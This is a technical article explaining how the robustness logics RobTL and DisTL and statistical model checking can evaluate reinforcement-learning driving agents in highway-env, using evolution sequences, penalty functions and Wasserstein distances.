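# Statistical model checking of learned driving agents with the robustness logics RobTL and DisTL

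## Learned drivers, temporal logic and statistical model checking

Statistical model checking decides whether a system with random behaviour meets a precisely stated requirement, with a known margin of error, by simulating the system many times and analysing the results statistically. RobTL (Robustness Temporal Logic) and DisTL (Distribution Temporal Logic) are formal languages for writing such requirements. In both, a system's behaviour is a probability distribution over everything the system might be doing at a given moment, rather than a single run. The basic RobTL formula limits the distance between the system's undisturbed behaviour and its behaviour after a specified disturbance, such as a sensor error. The basic DisTL formula limits the distance between the system's behaviour and a desired or hazardous behaviour specified by the user.

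RobTL and DisTL could be used to check driving software. An agent that learned to drive in a simulator may drive well there but badly when sensors, brakes or other drivers behave differently.

### A highway driver trained by reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error in an environment, here a traffic simulator. At each time step, the agent observes the environment's state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, partly at random, and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) gives the standard aim, which is to find the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, at most 1, can make later rewards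 count for less. In traffic, the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to increase the rewards without anyone writing down the resulting driving rule.

Many researchers train such drivers in highway-env, an open-source highway simulator. By default, according to the Farama Foundation's *Highway* documentation, the agent under test drives one car, called the ego car, on a straight four-lane road with 50 other vehicles for 40 seconds and makes one decision per second. The other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead.

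The agent's observation is a small table of numbers. The first row describes the ego car and the others describe nearby vehicles, with columns for presence, position along and across the road, and velocity in both directions. An example in the Farama Foundation's *Observations* documentation has the ego car at 15 metres per second and another car 8 metres ahead, 4 metres to the side and 1.5 metres per second slower. The simulator divides distances by 100 and speeds by 20, so the network receives 0.08, 0.04 and −0.075 for that car. A sensor error of three metres in the distance ahead would change the first number by 0.03, and the policy has no other input that could reveal the error.

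The agent chooses among five actions, which the Farama Foundation's *Actions* documentation names lane left, idle, lane right, faster and slower. Ordinary speed and steering controllers carry out the chosen action, so the network never steers directly. If the agent picks a lane change that would take it off the road, the simulator treats the choice as idle.

The reward has a speed term and a collision term:

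R = a · (v − v_min)/(v_max − v_min) − b · collision

Here v is the ego car's speed, a and b are weights, and "collision" is 1 after a crash and 0 otherwise. The highway task gives 0.4 for full speed, −1 for a collision and up to 0.1 for keeping right. It has no reward for a safe following distance. According to the Farama Foundation's *Rewards* documentation, the developers left this out on purpose because keeping a distance should emerge from learning, since the car ahead could brake at any time. The distance a policy learns to keep therefore depends on how the cars ahead braked during training, and by default those cars all follow the same model.

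A car can also crash often and still earn a high average reward. With the default weights, a car that holds 20 metres per second in the right-hand lane earns 0.1 per second, and a car at 30 metres per second earns 0.5. The simulator rescales these to about 0.73 and 1. Over 40 seconds, ignoring discounting, the slow car earns about 29 points and the fast one 40. A collision ends the run. If the fast car crashes at 20 seconds in half of its runs, it still averages about 30 points, so it scores higher than the slow car on the measure used in training.

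Scores recorded during training are also unreliable because the agent still tries random actions to explore, and its policy keeps changing while the scores are recorded. In *PyDSMC*, which presents a tool for statistical model checking of neural agents, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues compared training curves with separate evaluation runs on several standard tasks. The training curve mostly fell outside the confidence interval of the evaluation.

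Even a correctly measured average applies only to the conditions it was measured under. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) reports, for a single random seed, that a DQN agent (DQN trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action) succeeded in 63% of highway-env test episodes after 20,000 training steps and in 89% after 50,000. The longer-trained agent drove more slowly and changed lanes half as often. A buyer could not infer from either percentage how the agent would perform in heavier traffic. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tested the effect of heavier traffic in another driving task, training several drivers among 20 vehicles and testing them among 40. All of them did worse, and the best one's success rate fell from 0.57 to 0.33.

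A change of road can do even more harm. In *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026), a network trained to control a car at an intersection failed completely on a highway merge without further training. A new road layout is a severe test, but smaller changes can matter too, and they can combine. The experiments in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) varied traffic density and the size of an adversarial disturbance. Denser traffic did no significant harm to any driver when the disturbance was small, but three standard learning methods did worse in dense traffic than in light traffic when it was larger.

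*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) compares seven methods on an unprotected left turn. Three of them completed the turn in 100% of undisturbed episodes, so tests in normal conditions could not have predicted which of the three would cope with bad sensor data.

The evidence from highway-env is less dramatic. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, ran DQN policies under four traffic regimes, from stationary to strongly changing. The collision rate averaged 0.0855 on the highway task, with a standard deviation of 0.0205 between regimes, and 0.1119 on the merging task, with a standard deviation of 0.0616. A learned driver's collision rate therefore depends on both the driver and the traffic regime, although these averages do not show that collisions rose as traffic became less stable. The survey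 *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns more generally that a policy learned in an idealised environment might fail catastrophically if that environment changes slightly.

### Requirements over time

Since the reward adds speed and safety into one number, a separate language has to express demands such as "no collision at any moment". Temporal logic does this. It takes the ordinary connectives "and", "or" and "not" and adds operators about time, each with an interval attached. If φ and ψ stand for conditions that are true or false at each time step, the three main operators are:

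- **Always**, □[0,40] φ: the condition φ holds at every step from 0 to 40. "For the next 40 seconds the ego car touches no other vehicle."
- **Eventually**, ◇[0,10] φ: φ holds at some step from 0 to 10. "Within 10 seconds the ego car is in the right-hand lane."
- **Until**, φ U[0,15] ψ: ψ comes true at some step from 0 to 15, and φ holds at every step before that. "The ego car stays in its lane until the lane beside it is clear, which happens within 15 seconds."

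The other two operators can be defined using "until": "eventually φ" is "true until φ", and "always φ" is "not eventually not φ". Operators can also be nested. For example, the formula □[0,30] (gap < 10 → ◇[0,3] gap ≥ 20) means that whenever the gap to the car ahead drops below 10 metres during the first 30 seconds, the ego car restores it to at least 20 metres within 3 seconds.

Without time bounds, an "eventually" formula could never fail in a finite simulation, because the awaited event might still occur after the simulation ends. The bounds give every formula a horizon, the finite number of time steps needed to evaluate it. Evaluating the nested formula above requires 33 seconds of driving.

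### Counting successes in simulated runs

Classical model checking searches every state that a system can reach and either confirms the formula or produces a counterexample. The number of states tends to grow very rapidly as the model grows. Gu (2024), in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, reports this problem in the closely related task of computing a collision-free driving strategy by exhaustive search, where computation time rose exponentially as the maximum driving time rose linearly. Exhaustive tools also need a model of the environment in a special modelling language, but most simulators for reinforcement learning are ordinary programs that offer little more than commands to reset the scene and advance it by one step.

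Statistical model checking needs only those two commands. To check "no collision for 40 seconds", one simulates N independent runs, each with freshly drawn random traffic, and sets Xᵢ = 1 if run i satisfies the formula and Xᵢ = 0 otherwise. The fraction of successful runs, p̂ = (X₁ + … + X_N)/N, estimates the true probability p that a run satisfies the formula.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of this estimate. For N independent scores between 0 and 1, the probability that p̂ misses p by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). Setting that expression equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for N gives the sample size:

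N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Suppose the estimate should lie within one percentage point of the truth with 95% confidence, so that ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Then ln(40) is about 3.689, and dividing by 0.0002 gives 18,445 runs after rounding up. At 40 seconds each, that is about 205 hours of simulated driving. Halving ε quadruples the number of runs, while cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 only about doubles it. The number of runs does not depend on how many cars are on the road or how large the neural network is, although both affect how long each run takes to compute.

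Other formulas need fewer runs, but some of them are unsound. Gros and colleagues call an interval method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level, whatever that value is. Hoeffding's bound is sound, but the textbook interval based on the normal distribution is not, and it can fail badly for rare events, which are the ones that matter in driving. In one of their examples, an agent crossing a grid with moving obstacles had no collisions in 1,000 runs, and the normal method returned an interval from 0 to 0. For the same data, the Clopper-Pearson method, a sound alternative for success rates, would put the upper end at about 0.0037, so a rate of about one collision in 270 runs is still compatible with the result.

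The same group's grid example also shows why it is useful to check several properties separately. The agent reached its goal in 49% of runs and never hit anything, but it often stood still until time ran out. Its average discounted reward was a poor 0.14, which on its own might have suggested reckless movement.

Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical model checking of a dynamic vehicle platoon*, applied the method to a convoy of four vehicles. The controller is hand-written rather than learned, but the check works the same way. The requirement was that consecutive vehicles never collide during 300 seconds. On dry asphalt, with a desired gap of 15 metres, all 138 simulated runs met it, and the tool reported a probability of at least 0.97 at 97% confidence. That bound still allows collisions in up to 3% of five-minute trips. On ice, with the same desired gap and a lower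 limit on engine torque, only 459 of 1,271 runs succeeded, or about 36%, which is at the upper edge of the published interval of 0.30 to 0.36. The lower torque limit did not cause the drop, since the dry-road result was the same for every torque limit tested.

The dry-road check gave no indication of the result on ice. Each check estimates a probability for one set of conditions, so measuring how much a change in conditions matters requires running a second check and comparing the two.

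### Two meanings of robustness

The word "robustness" has two easily confused technical senses in this field. In Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a temporal logic for real-valued quantities such as speed and distance, it means the margin by which a trajectory satisfies a formula. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues define the robustness of "f > b" at a given moment as f − b. The robustness of an "and" formula is the smaller of its two parts' margins, and that of an "or" formula is the larger, so "always" takes the minimum over the interval and "eventually" the maximum. If the gap must always exceed 10 metres and its smallest value in a run is 13 metres, the robustness is 3. If the smallest value is 8 metres, the robustness is −2, and the negative sign marks a violation.

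In the broader engineering sense, robustness is the ability to keep working when conditions change. A large margin in one run does not prove that a system has this ability. For example, one driver's smallest gap might exceed the limit by 6 metres in normal conditions but fall 1 metre short of it when the brakes weaken, while a second driver's margin drops only from 3 metres to 2.5 under the same change. By the STL measure, the first driver is more robust in normal conditions, even though only the second keeps the required gap with weak brakes.

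RobTL is about the second sense. A RobTL formula compares all possible trajectories of two systems, where the second is the first under a disturbance. Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini (2024), in *RobTL*, contrast this with two older ways of stating quantitative requirements. Probabilistic versions of classical temporal logic state properties of single trajectories and bound how likely they are. Logics for hyperproperties relate several independent trajectories of the same system. *RobTL* describes the logic as the only existing temporal logic for distances between the behaviours of systems.

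"Keeps working when conditions change" still covers a lot. For cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, Castiglioni and colleagues list five kinds of robustness from earlier literature. The driving examples here are only illustrations:

1. Input/output robustness: a slightly different sensor reading leads to a slightly different action.
2. Robustness with respect to system parameters: the controller still works if the car is heavier than its designers assumed.
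3. Robustness in real-time implementation: it still works on a real computer, with real delays.
4. Robustness due to an unpredictable environment: it still works when the road or other drivers do something unexpected.
5. Robustness to faults: it still works when a component breaks.

They designed RobTL for the fourth kind and plan to extend it to the others. In practice the kinds overlap. In their paper's main example, attackers falsify an engine's temperature signal and switch off its cooling, but an engineer could equally classify a false reading or a failed cooling system as a fault.

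### From evolution sequences to the highway

Castiglioni and colleagues introduced the approach's underlying model, the evolution sequence, in papers of 2021 and 2023. An evolution sequence is a list of probability distributions over the values of all relevant variables, with one distribution for each time step. RobTL appeared as a preprint in 2022 and at CONCUR, a conference on concurrency theory, in 2024. DisTL dates from 2023, as does the first paper on STARK, the Java tool that simulates evolution sequences and checks formulas on them. The 2025 highway study applies RobTL to a hand-written controller and discusses DisTL for learned agents.

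## Representing a driver in traffic as a sequence of distributions

Building an evolution sequence for a driver starts with a list of variables. In *RobTL*, Castiglioni and colleagues allow four kinds: physical quantities, sensor readings, actuator settings and internal variables of the software. A data state gives each variable a value at one time step. The data space is the set of all possible data states.

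As an invented illustration, take an ego car that follows one other car in a single lane, with time steps of one second. Six variables describe the scene:

| Variable | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| g | true gap to the car ahead | 0 to 200 m |
| ĝ | sensed gap | 0 to 200 m |
| v | speed of the ego car | 0 to 40 m/s |
| u | speed of the car ahead | 0 to 40 m/s |
| a | acceleration command | −5 to 3 m/s² |
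| c | crash flag | 0 or 1 |

The true gap and the sensed gap are separate variables because the policy receives only the sensed gap, while a crash depends on the true one. *DisTL*, by Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini, gives a similar example, in which a vehicle with a noisy speed sensor drives in a straight line towards a toll booth 10 kilometres away. A hand-written controller decides at fixed intervals whether to accelerate or brake.

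### One second of driving

*A framework to measure the robustness of programs in the unpredictable environment* (Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini, 2021) divides each time step into two parts. The program first reads the data state and changes some of the variables. The environment then makes its own changes, partly at random.

Suppose the true gap is 30 metres and the sensor reports 28. The ego car drives at 25 metres per second and the car ahead at 22. One second then goes as follows:

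1. The reading of 28 metres is already in the data state, because the environment wrote it there at the end of the previous second.
2. The policy receives the sensed gap and the two speeds, and outputs an acceleration of −2 m/s².
3. The program sets the command a to −2.
4. The environment draws an acceleration w for the car ahead, uniformly between −4 and 2 m/s², and moves both cars. The new gap is 30 + (22 − 25) + (w + 2)/2 = 28 + w/2 metres, so it lies between 26 and 29.
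5. The environment sets the crash flag to 1 if the cars touched during the second. It also writes a new sensor reading, equal to the new gap plus a random error of up to 2 metres either way.

One data state can therefore lead to many others, with different probabilities. For a data state d and a set B of data states, the function "step" gives the probability step(d)(B) that the system moves from d into B in one time step. If B is the set of all data states with a gap below 27 metres, the system moves from d into B only if the car ahead brakes harder than 2 m/s². This happens in a third of cases, so step(d)(B) = 1/3.

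Such a function is a Markov kernel. It assigns each data state a probability distribution over next data states, and it is measurable, a technical condition that ensures one can average its values. This distribution depends only on the current data state, not on how the system reached it.

### From one step to the next

Let μ be the distribution of the data state at the start. The evolution sequence S₀, S₁, S₂, … then follows from μ and step:

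S₀(B) = μ(B)

Sᵢ₊₁(B) = ∫ step(d)(B) dSᵢ(d)

The integral averages the probability of moving from a data state d into B over every d that the system could be in at step i, weighting each d by how probable it is.

In the example, μ puts all its probability on the one data state described above, so S₁ is step(d). For S₂, suppose the policy commands −2 again whatever it reads, and let B be the set of data states with a gap below 23 metres. If w₁ and w₂ are the other car's accelerations in the first and second seconds, the gap after two seconds is 28 + 1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ metres. When w₁ = −4, this gap is below 23 metres with probability 1. As w₁ rises from −4 to −2, that probability falls linearly to 0, and it stays there for higher values. A third of runs have w₁ between −4 and −2, and the gap ends up below 23 metres in half of those, so S₂(B) = 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/6.

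Few systems allow such a calculation by hand, so in practice a tool estimates the distributions from many simulated runs.

The 2021 framework starts every system from a single data state, whereas *RobTL* allows any starting distribution, which suits highway-env better. The Intelligent Driver Model is a fixed formula, so if all the other cars follow it exactly, the traffic adds no randomness after the start. Most of the randomness then comes from the cars' positions and speeds at step 0, which the starting distribution μ should represent.

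### Where the neural network goes

A neural policy belongs in the program's part of the step. In the 2021 framework, a program evaluates expressions on the data state and assigns the results to variables. The expressions may use any measurable function, and standard neural networks are measurable even if their last operation picks one of five actions. The whole network can therefore be a single function that maps ĝ, v and u to a.

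In the notation of reinforcement learning, the kernel is

step(d)(B) = Σₐ π(a | o(d)) · T(d, a)(B)

Here o(d) is the part of the data state that the policy observes, π(a | o(d)) is the probability that the policy picks action a, and T(d, a) is the simulator's distribution over next data states after action a. If the policy always picks the same action in the same situation, only one term of the sum is nonzero.

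The network's weights need no variables as long as they stay fixed. Castiglioni and colleagues treat constants the same way in their main example, a controller that regulates the water level in three connected tanks. They leave the controller's tolerance for deviations, a property of the program, out of the data space because nothing changes it during a run. If the network kept learning while it drove, every weight would need a variable.

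The tanks, the engine in *RobTL* and the toll booth vehicle all have short hand-written controllers, so the claim that the model can accommodate a neural policy rests on the definitions, not these examples.

### What the model requires

Each variable must have either finitely many possible values or a closed, bounded range, so that distances between distributions are well defined. A car's position along an endless road has no upper limit, but over 40 seconds at no more than 40 metres per second it changes by at most 1,600 metres. Sensor errors are harder to bound, because a normal distribution allows errors of any size. The tank example has the same problem because its inflow changes by a normally distributed amount at each step, and there the environment cuts off any value below zero or above the maximum.

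Within these ranges, the values can be continuous. Castiglioni and colleagues argue that a model with finitely many states would have to merge neighbouring data states or make some unreachable, and would then miss small changes. For example, a model that divided the gap into 5-metre cells would put readings of 21 and 24 metres in the same cell, so it could miss a sensor error of 3 metres.

The model has to advance time in steps. *EvTL* (Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini, 2022), which presents a forerunner of DisTL, describes this as an abstraction. Software acts at a fixed frequency while the physical world changes continuously, and the model records only the total change from one step to the next, so it can miss a crash that happens within a step. Suppose a step lasts one second and the gap is 0.3 metres. The ego car is travelling 2 m/s faster than the car ahead and brakes at 5 m/s², while the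 other car holds its speed. The cars touch within the first half-second, but a calculation that ignored the contact would give a gap of 0.8 metres at the end of the step. The environment must therefore check for contact throughout the step.

The data state must also contain everything that influences what happens next, including the policy's memory. Some driving policies receive the last few observations stacked together, and others use a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. If the data state left out this memory, the same data state could lead to different actions, so no single distribution step(d) would describe what follows.

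Extra variables can hold the past readings or internal state that a policy depends on. The engine example stores the last six temperature readings in six variables and shifts them along by one at each step. A policy that receives the current and the three previous values of ĝ, v and u needs nine extra variables. A recurrent network with an internal state of 128 numbers needs 128, each with a bounded range.

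*RobTL* and *DisTL* define the step function on data states alone and count the software's internal variables as data, so anything a policy remembers has to be a variable. This requirement is easy to miss because the definitions changed between papers. In 2021 Castiglioni and colleagues proved that their step function is a Markov kernel on pairs of a program state and a data state. Their engine controller, for instance, leaves the cooling on for five steps at a time, and its place in that cycle is part of the program state.

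The observation table in highway-env lists only vehicles near the ego car, but a car outside the table may affect the ego car two seconds later. A data state for the default task therefore also needs all 50 other vehicles and any information their driving rules store, such as the lane a car is moving into.

### What the distributions leave out

Each distribution in an evolution sequence covers all the variables jointly, so it preserves the relations between them at that moment. In S₁, for instance, small gaps occur with low speeds of the car ahead, because both result from hard braking. However, the sequence does not record which data state at one step led to which data state at the next.

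Suppose the data state recorded only whether the two cars are currently touching, and that 2% of runs are in contact at each of ten steps. If these are always the same runs, perhaps because the cars stay locked together after a crash, 2% of runs have a collision. If they are different runs each time, 20% do. If contact at each step were independent of the other steps, 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, would. The probability of contact is 2% at every step in all three cases, so the distributions of this variable don't determine how many runs have a collision.

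The kernel and the simulated runs still contain the missing information, and the crash flag c adds it to the distributions. The environment sets c to 1 at the first contact and never resets it, so the probability that c = 1 at the last step is the probability that a collision has happened by then. If 2% of runs are in contact at each step, the probability that c = 1 stays at 2% when they are always the same runs, but rises by two percentage points per step, reaching 20% at step ten, when they are different runs each time.

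Simulators such as highway-env end a run when the ego car crashes, but the evolution sequence needs a data state for that run at every later step. A simple solution is to leave the crashed cars where they are, with c = 1. Dropping the crashed runs would distort the later distributions. If a driver crashed at 20 seconds in half of its runs and never at any other time, the distributions for the remaining seconds would cover only the other half and show no crashes.

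The engine example has a similar variable for wear, called "stress", which starts at 0 and never falls. It rises by 0.02, up to a maximum of 1, at each step for which more than three of the last six temperatures were at or above 100. A value of 0.1 means there have been five such steps, regardless of when they occurred.

Other requirements on whole trajectories need other variables. To check that the ego car restores a gap of 20 metres within 3 seconds whenever the gap falls below 10, the user can add a counter that starts when the gap falls below 10 and resets when it reaches 20. A second flag, which also stays set, records whether the counter has ever passed 3 seconds. This works for any requirement that a fixed number of bounded variables can track, but the user has to know which requirements matter before computing the distributions.

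Distributions make it possible to state requirements that no single run could satisfy or violate. For example, we can require that the stopping positions of the vehicle in Castiglioni and colleagues' *DisTL* example, taken together, follow a bell curve centred on the toll booth. Earlier probabilistic logics cannot express this requirement because they evaluate one trajectory at a time, though they can express how likely the vehicle is to stop within a given distance of the booth.

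*EvTL* gives a more consequential example from the decommissioning of nuclear power plants. To estimate the risk that burning hydrogen bursts a reactor building, engineers compare the distribution of the pressure with that of the pressure the building can withstand. According to Castiglioni and colleagues, this requires knowing more than the probability that each pressure lies in a certain interval.

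### Why not an established model?

Researchers already had several models for systems with random behaviour. A labelled Markov chain is a set of states, with probabilities of moving between them and labels for the basic facts that hold in each. A stochastic hybrid system combines distinct modes, such as "braking" and "cruising", with continuous and partly random motion within each mode. In *RobTL*, Castiglioni and colleagues call their reason for preferring evolution sequences "purely technical". The older models describe behaviour as a set of trajectories, while an evolution sequence combines the effects of all trajectories at each step. Castiglioni and colleagues consider this essential for robustness, because a property of the sequence then reflects even the slightest change caused by uncertainty.

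Another reason, which they give when comparing their model with discrete-time stochastic hybrid systems, is that users can specify the software and the environment independently. The 2021 paper uses this to run a normal engine controller and a sabotaged one in the same environment. For driving, one could keep the traffic and swap in a second network, or keep the network and make the traffic denser, and then compute a new evolution sequence. The paper also criticises earlier models, including Markov decision processes, for leaving the environment implicit or treating it as deterministic.

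That criticism is weak for learned drivers. Reinforcement learning normally uses Markov decision processes, which already separate the policy π from the environment's random response T, as in the formula for step above. Any discrete-time Markov chain also yields a sequence of distributions through the same recursion. The older models can therefore describe every driver that evolution sequences can. Evolution sequences are still convenient for a logic, because one can compare two drivers, or one driver with and without a sensor fault, by comparing their distributions step by step.

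## Measuring how much worse one behaviour is than another

A sensor fault can change gaps, speeds and commands at once. Some of these changes are harmful, some neutral and some beneficial. To measure the harm, a user of RobTL or DisTL picks one objective and scores every data state on it. The distance between two behaviours then depends only on those scores.

### Penalty functions

A penalty function ρ gives each data state d a number ρ(d) between 0 and 1. The penalty is 0 when the relevant variables have their desired values, and it grows as they move away from them. For the ego car that follows one other car, three penalties could be:

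| Penalty | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lost safety gap | ρ_gap(d) = max{0, 1 − g/40} | a gap of 30 m costs 0.25 |
| Lost speed | ρ_speed(d) = max{0, 1 − v/30} | a speed of 24 m/s costs 0.2 |
| Crash flag | ρ_crash(d) = c | a crash costs 1 |

The desired gap is at least 40 metres and the desired speed is at least 30 metres per second. The first formula uses the true gap g. If it used the sensed gap ĝ, it would not count 10 metres of lost gap whenever the sensor read 10 metres too high.

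In *RobTL*, Castiglioni and colleagues define similar penalties for their engine. One is the stress level. Another is the difference between the true temperature and the value that reaches the controller, divided by 150, the top of the temperature range. A third is 1 when the engine's intrusion detector raises a warning and 0 otherwise.

A penalty can also use a variable that records the past. The engine's variable for missed alarms stores the average, over all steps so far, of the stress that the detector failed to report. If the stress level at a step is 0.3, the step adds 0.3 to the sum being averaged when the detector reports no problem, and nothing when it raises a warning.

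The right penalty depends on the task. The vehicle in *DisTL* must be stationary at the toll booth, so Castiglioni and colleagues divide its speed by the maximum speed of 40 metres per second. A speed of 10 metres per second then gives a penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.67 under the highway penalty above. They treat the penalty as part of the requirement, not as a property of the system, and it may change from one time step to the next.

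The 2021 framework requires penalties to be continuous, so that a tiny change in the data state cannot make the penalty jump. The crash flag meets this condition because it has only two possible values, so it cannot change by a tiny amount. A penalty that jumped from 0 to 1 as the gap fell below 10 metres would violate it.

### A one-sided distance

The distance from a data state d₁ to a data state d₂ is the increase in the penalty, if there is one:

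m(d₁, d₂) = max{ρ(d₂) − ρ(d₁), 0}

Suppose the gap is 30 metres in d₁ and 20 metres in d₂. The gap penalties are 0.25 and 0.5, so m(d₁, d₂) = 0.25. In the other direction m(d₂, d₁) = 0, because d₁ is no worse than d₂.

This makes m a hemimetric. Unlike an ordinary metric, a hemimetric need not be symmetric and can give distance 0 to different objects. Under the gap penalty, for example, two data states with the same gap have distance 0 even if the ego car is much slower in one of them. The triangle inequality still holds, so the distance from d₁ to d₃ is at most the distance from d₁ to d₂ plus that from d₂ to d₃.

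Castiglioni and colleagues chose a hemimetric in *EvTL* because it can express whether one system is better than another. Suppose one fault shrinks the gap from 30 metres to 20 and another widens it from 30 to 40. Both change the penalty by 0.25, so a symmetric distance would rate them as equally bad. The hemimetric gives 0.25 for the first and 0 for the second. If the second fault also makes the car needlessly slow, the speed penalty will show it.

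### Pairing nominal and perturbed runs

To extend this distance from single data states to distributions, we simulate the nominal and the perturbed behaviour equally many times and compare the runs at the same time step. We pair each nominal run with one perturbed run, compute how much worse the perturbed run is in each pair, and average the results.

The average depends on the pairing. Suppose both groups consist of one run with penalty 0 and one with penalty 1. Pairing runs with equal penalties gives an average of 0. Pairing 0 with 1 and 1 with 0 gives (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, although the two groups are identical. The Wasserstein distance avoids this artificial difference by using the pairing with the lowest average.

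For general distributions μ and ν, couplings take the place of pairings. A coupling is a joint distribution of two data states in which the first, taken alone, has distribution μ and the second has distribution ν. It may divide the probability of one data state among several partners. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest expected distance that any coupling can achieve:

W(μ, ν) = inf over all couplings w of ∫ m(d, d′) dw(d, d′)

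Here "inf" is the greatest lower bound, which for practical purposes is the minimum. W(μ, ν) measures how much worse ν is than μ. Castiglioni and colleagues give two reasons for choosing W over the many other distances between distributions. It keeps the properties of the underlying distance, so W is also a hemimetric between 0 and 1, and simulated samples give good approximations of it.

### Why sorting is enough

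A hundred nominal and a hundred perturbed runs can be paired in 100! ways, a number with 158 digits. Finding the pairing with the smallest total m can be hard when each run is a point in a high-dimensional space. But m depends on the data states only through their penalties, so each run reduces to one number.

For numbers, sorting both lists and matching them in order gives a pairing with the smallest average increase, where decreases count as 0. Suppose the nominal penalties are 0 and 0.3 and the perturbed ones are 0.2 and 0.4. The sorted pairing has increases of 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.15. The crossed pairing has an increase of 0.4 and a decrease of 0.1, so its average is 0.2. Sorting always works because uncrossing two pairs never raises the average, and repeating this turns any pairing into the sorted one.

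The same idea works for whole distributions. Let F_μ⁻¹(r) be the r-quantile of the penalty under μ, roughly the value that a fraction r of runs do not exceed. Then

W(μ, ν) = ∫₀¹ max{F_ν⁻¹(r) − F_μ⁻¹(r), 0} dr

In an appendix to *EvTL*, Castiglioni and colleagues use this formula to derive the calculation for samples. Let ω₁ ≤ … ≤ ω_N be the sorted nominal penalties and ν₁ ≤ … ≤ ν_ℓN the sorted perturbed ones, with ℓ perturbed runs for every nominal run. The estimate of the distance is

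(1/ℓN) · Σ max{ν_h − ω_⌈h/ℓ⌉, 0}, summed over h = 1, …, ℓN

where ⌈h/ℓ⌉ means h/ℓ rounded up, so each nominal penalty serves as the partner of ℓ perturbed ones. Sorting dominates the computing time, which grows only slightly faster than the number of runs. The estimate has a sampling error that shrinks as the number of runs grows.

### Two examples by hand

Suppose four nominal runs have penalties 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and four perturbed runs have 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. Both lists are already sorted:

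| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal penalty | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Perturbed penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Increase from nominal to perturbed | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Increase from perturbed to nominal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance from nominal to perturbed is 0.1, and the distance from perturbed to nominal is 0. In this case, subtracting the average penalties gives the same answer.

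Now suppose two nominal runs both have penalty 0.2, while the two perturbed runs have penalties 0 and 0.4. Under the gap penalty, this means the nominal car keeps 32 metres in both runs, while the perturbed car keeps at least 40 metres in one run and only 24 in the other. The sorted pairs are (0.2, 0) and (0.2, 0.4). From nominal to perturbed, the increases are 0 and 0.2, so the distance is their average, 0.1. From perturbed to nominal, the increases are 0.2 and 0, so the distance is also 0.1. The average penalty is 0.2 in both groups, so comparing averages would miss this difference.

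Both examples follow from the identity max{x, 0} − max{−x, 0} = x, which holds for any number x. Applying it to every sorted pair shows that W(μ, ν) − W(ν, μ) equals the average penalty under ν minus the average under μ. The distance W(μ, ν) is therefore never smaller than the rise in the average penalty from μ to ν, and it is larger whenever some quantiles of the penalty improve while others get worse.

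The logics rely on *Risk excess measures induced by hemi-metrics* (Faugeras and Rüschendorf, 2018) for this use of the Wasserstein distance. Faugeras and Rüschendorf make a similar point about risk in general. They argue that reducing each of two risks to one number and subtracting misses part of the excess, because two risks of equal overall size can still differ greatly in their components. They write the riskier distribution first, the reverse of the order in RobTL.

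### What the pairing ignores

The sorted pairing matches the worst nominal run with the worst perturbed run, even if the two took place in different traffic. Suppose a driver meets two traffic situations equally often. Its nominal penalties are 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second, and a fault swaps them. The distance is then 0 in both directions, although the fault raised the penalty in the first situation from 0 to 0.5. A distance of 0 thus means that the distribution of penalties has not got worse, but the fault can still do harm in some situations.

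The distance is also an average over all runs. Under the gap penalty, a distance of 0.01 could mean that the car drives 0.4 metres closer in every run, or that the gap shrinks from 40 metres to zero in one run out of 100. Using the crash penalty would distinguish these cases. Faugeras and Rüschendorf describe another option, a measure of tail risk that integrates the difference between quantiles only from some level α up to 1. With α = 0.95, only the worst 5% of runs would count. The basic distance in RobTL and DisTL always integrates over the whole range from 0 to 1.

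### Crash probability as a special case

The crash penalty makes the distance easy to interpret. Suppose 2 of 100 nominal runs and 5 of 100 perturbed runs have crashed by a certain step. The sorted nominal list has 98 zeros followed by 2 ones, and the sorted perturbed list has 95 zeros followed by 5 ones. The lists differ only at positions 96, 97 and 98, by 1 each, so the distance is 3/100 = 0.03.

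In general, let p be the nominal probability of a crash and q the perturbed one. The nominal quantile is 0 up to r = 1 − p and 1 above it, and the perturbed quantile changes from 0 to 1 at r = 1 − q. If q is larger than p, the quantiles differ by 1 on an interval of length q − p. If it is not, the perturbed quantile is never the higher of the two. Therefore

W(μ, ν) = max{q − p, 0}

which is the increase in the probability that a crash has happened by that step.

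The engine's warning penalty works the same way, except that the warning, unlike the crash flag, can switch off again. The distance at a given step therefore depends only on the warnings active at that step. *RobTL* uses this penalty to describe a stealthy attack, which raises the engine's stress by a certain amount while hardly raising the probability of a warning.

The increase does not show the starting level. A rise from 0% to 3% and a rise from 40% to 43% both give a distance of 0.03, and a driver that crashes in every nominal run has a distance of 0 under any disturbance.

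### From one time step to a whole drive

The evolution metric combines the distances at different time steps by taking the largest. In *DisTL*, Castiglioni and colleagues define it for two evolution sequences S and S′ and a finite set OT of observation times, the time steps at which the user wants to compare them:

E(S, S′) = max over τ in OT of W(S_τ, S′_τ)

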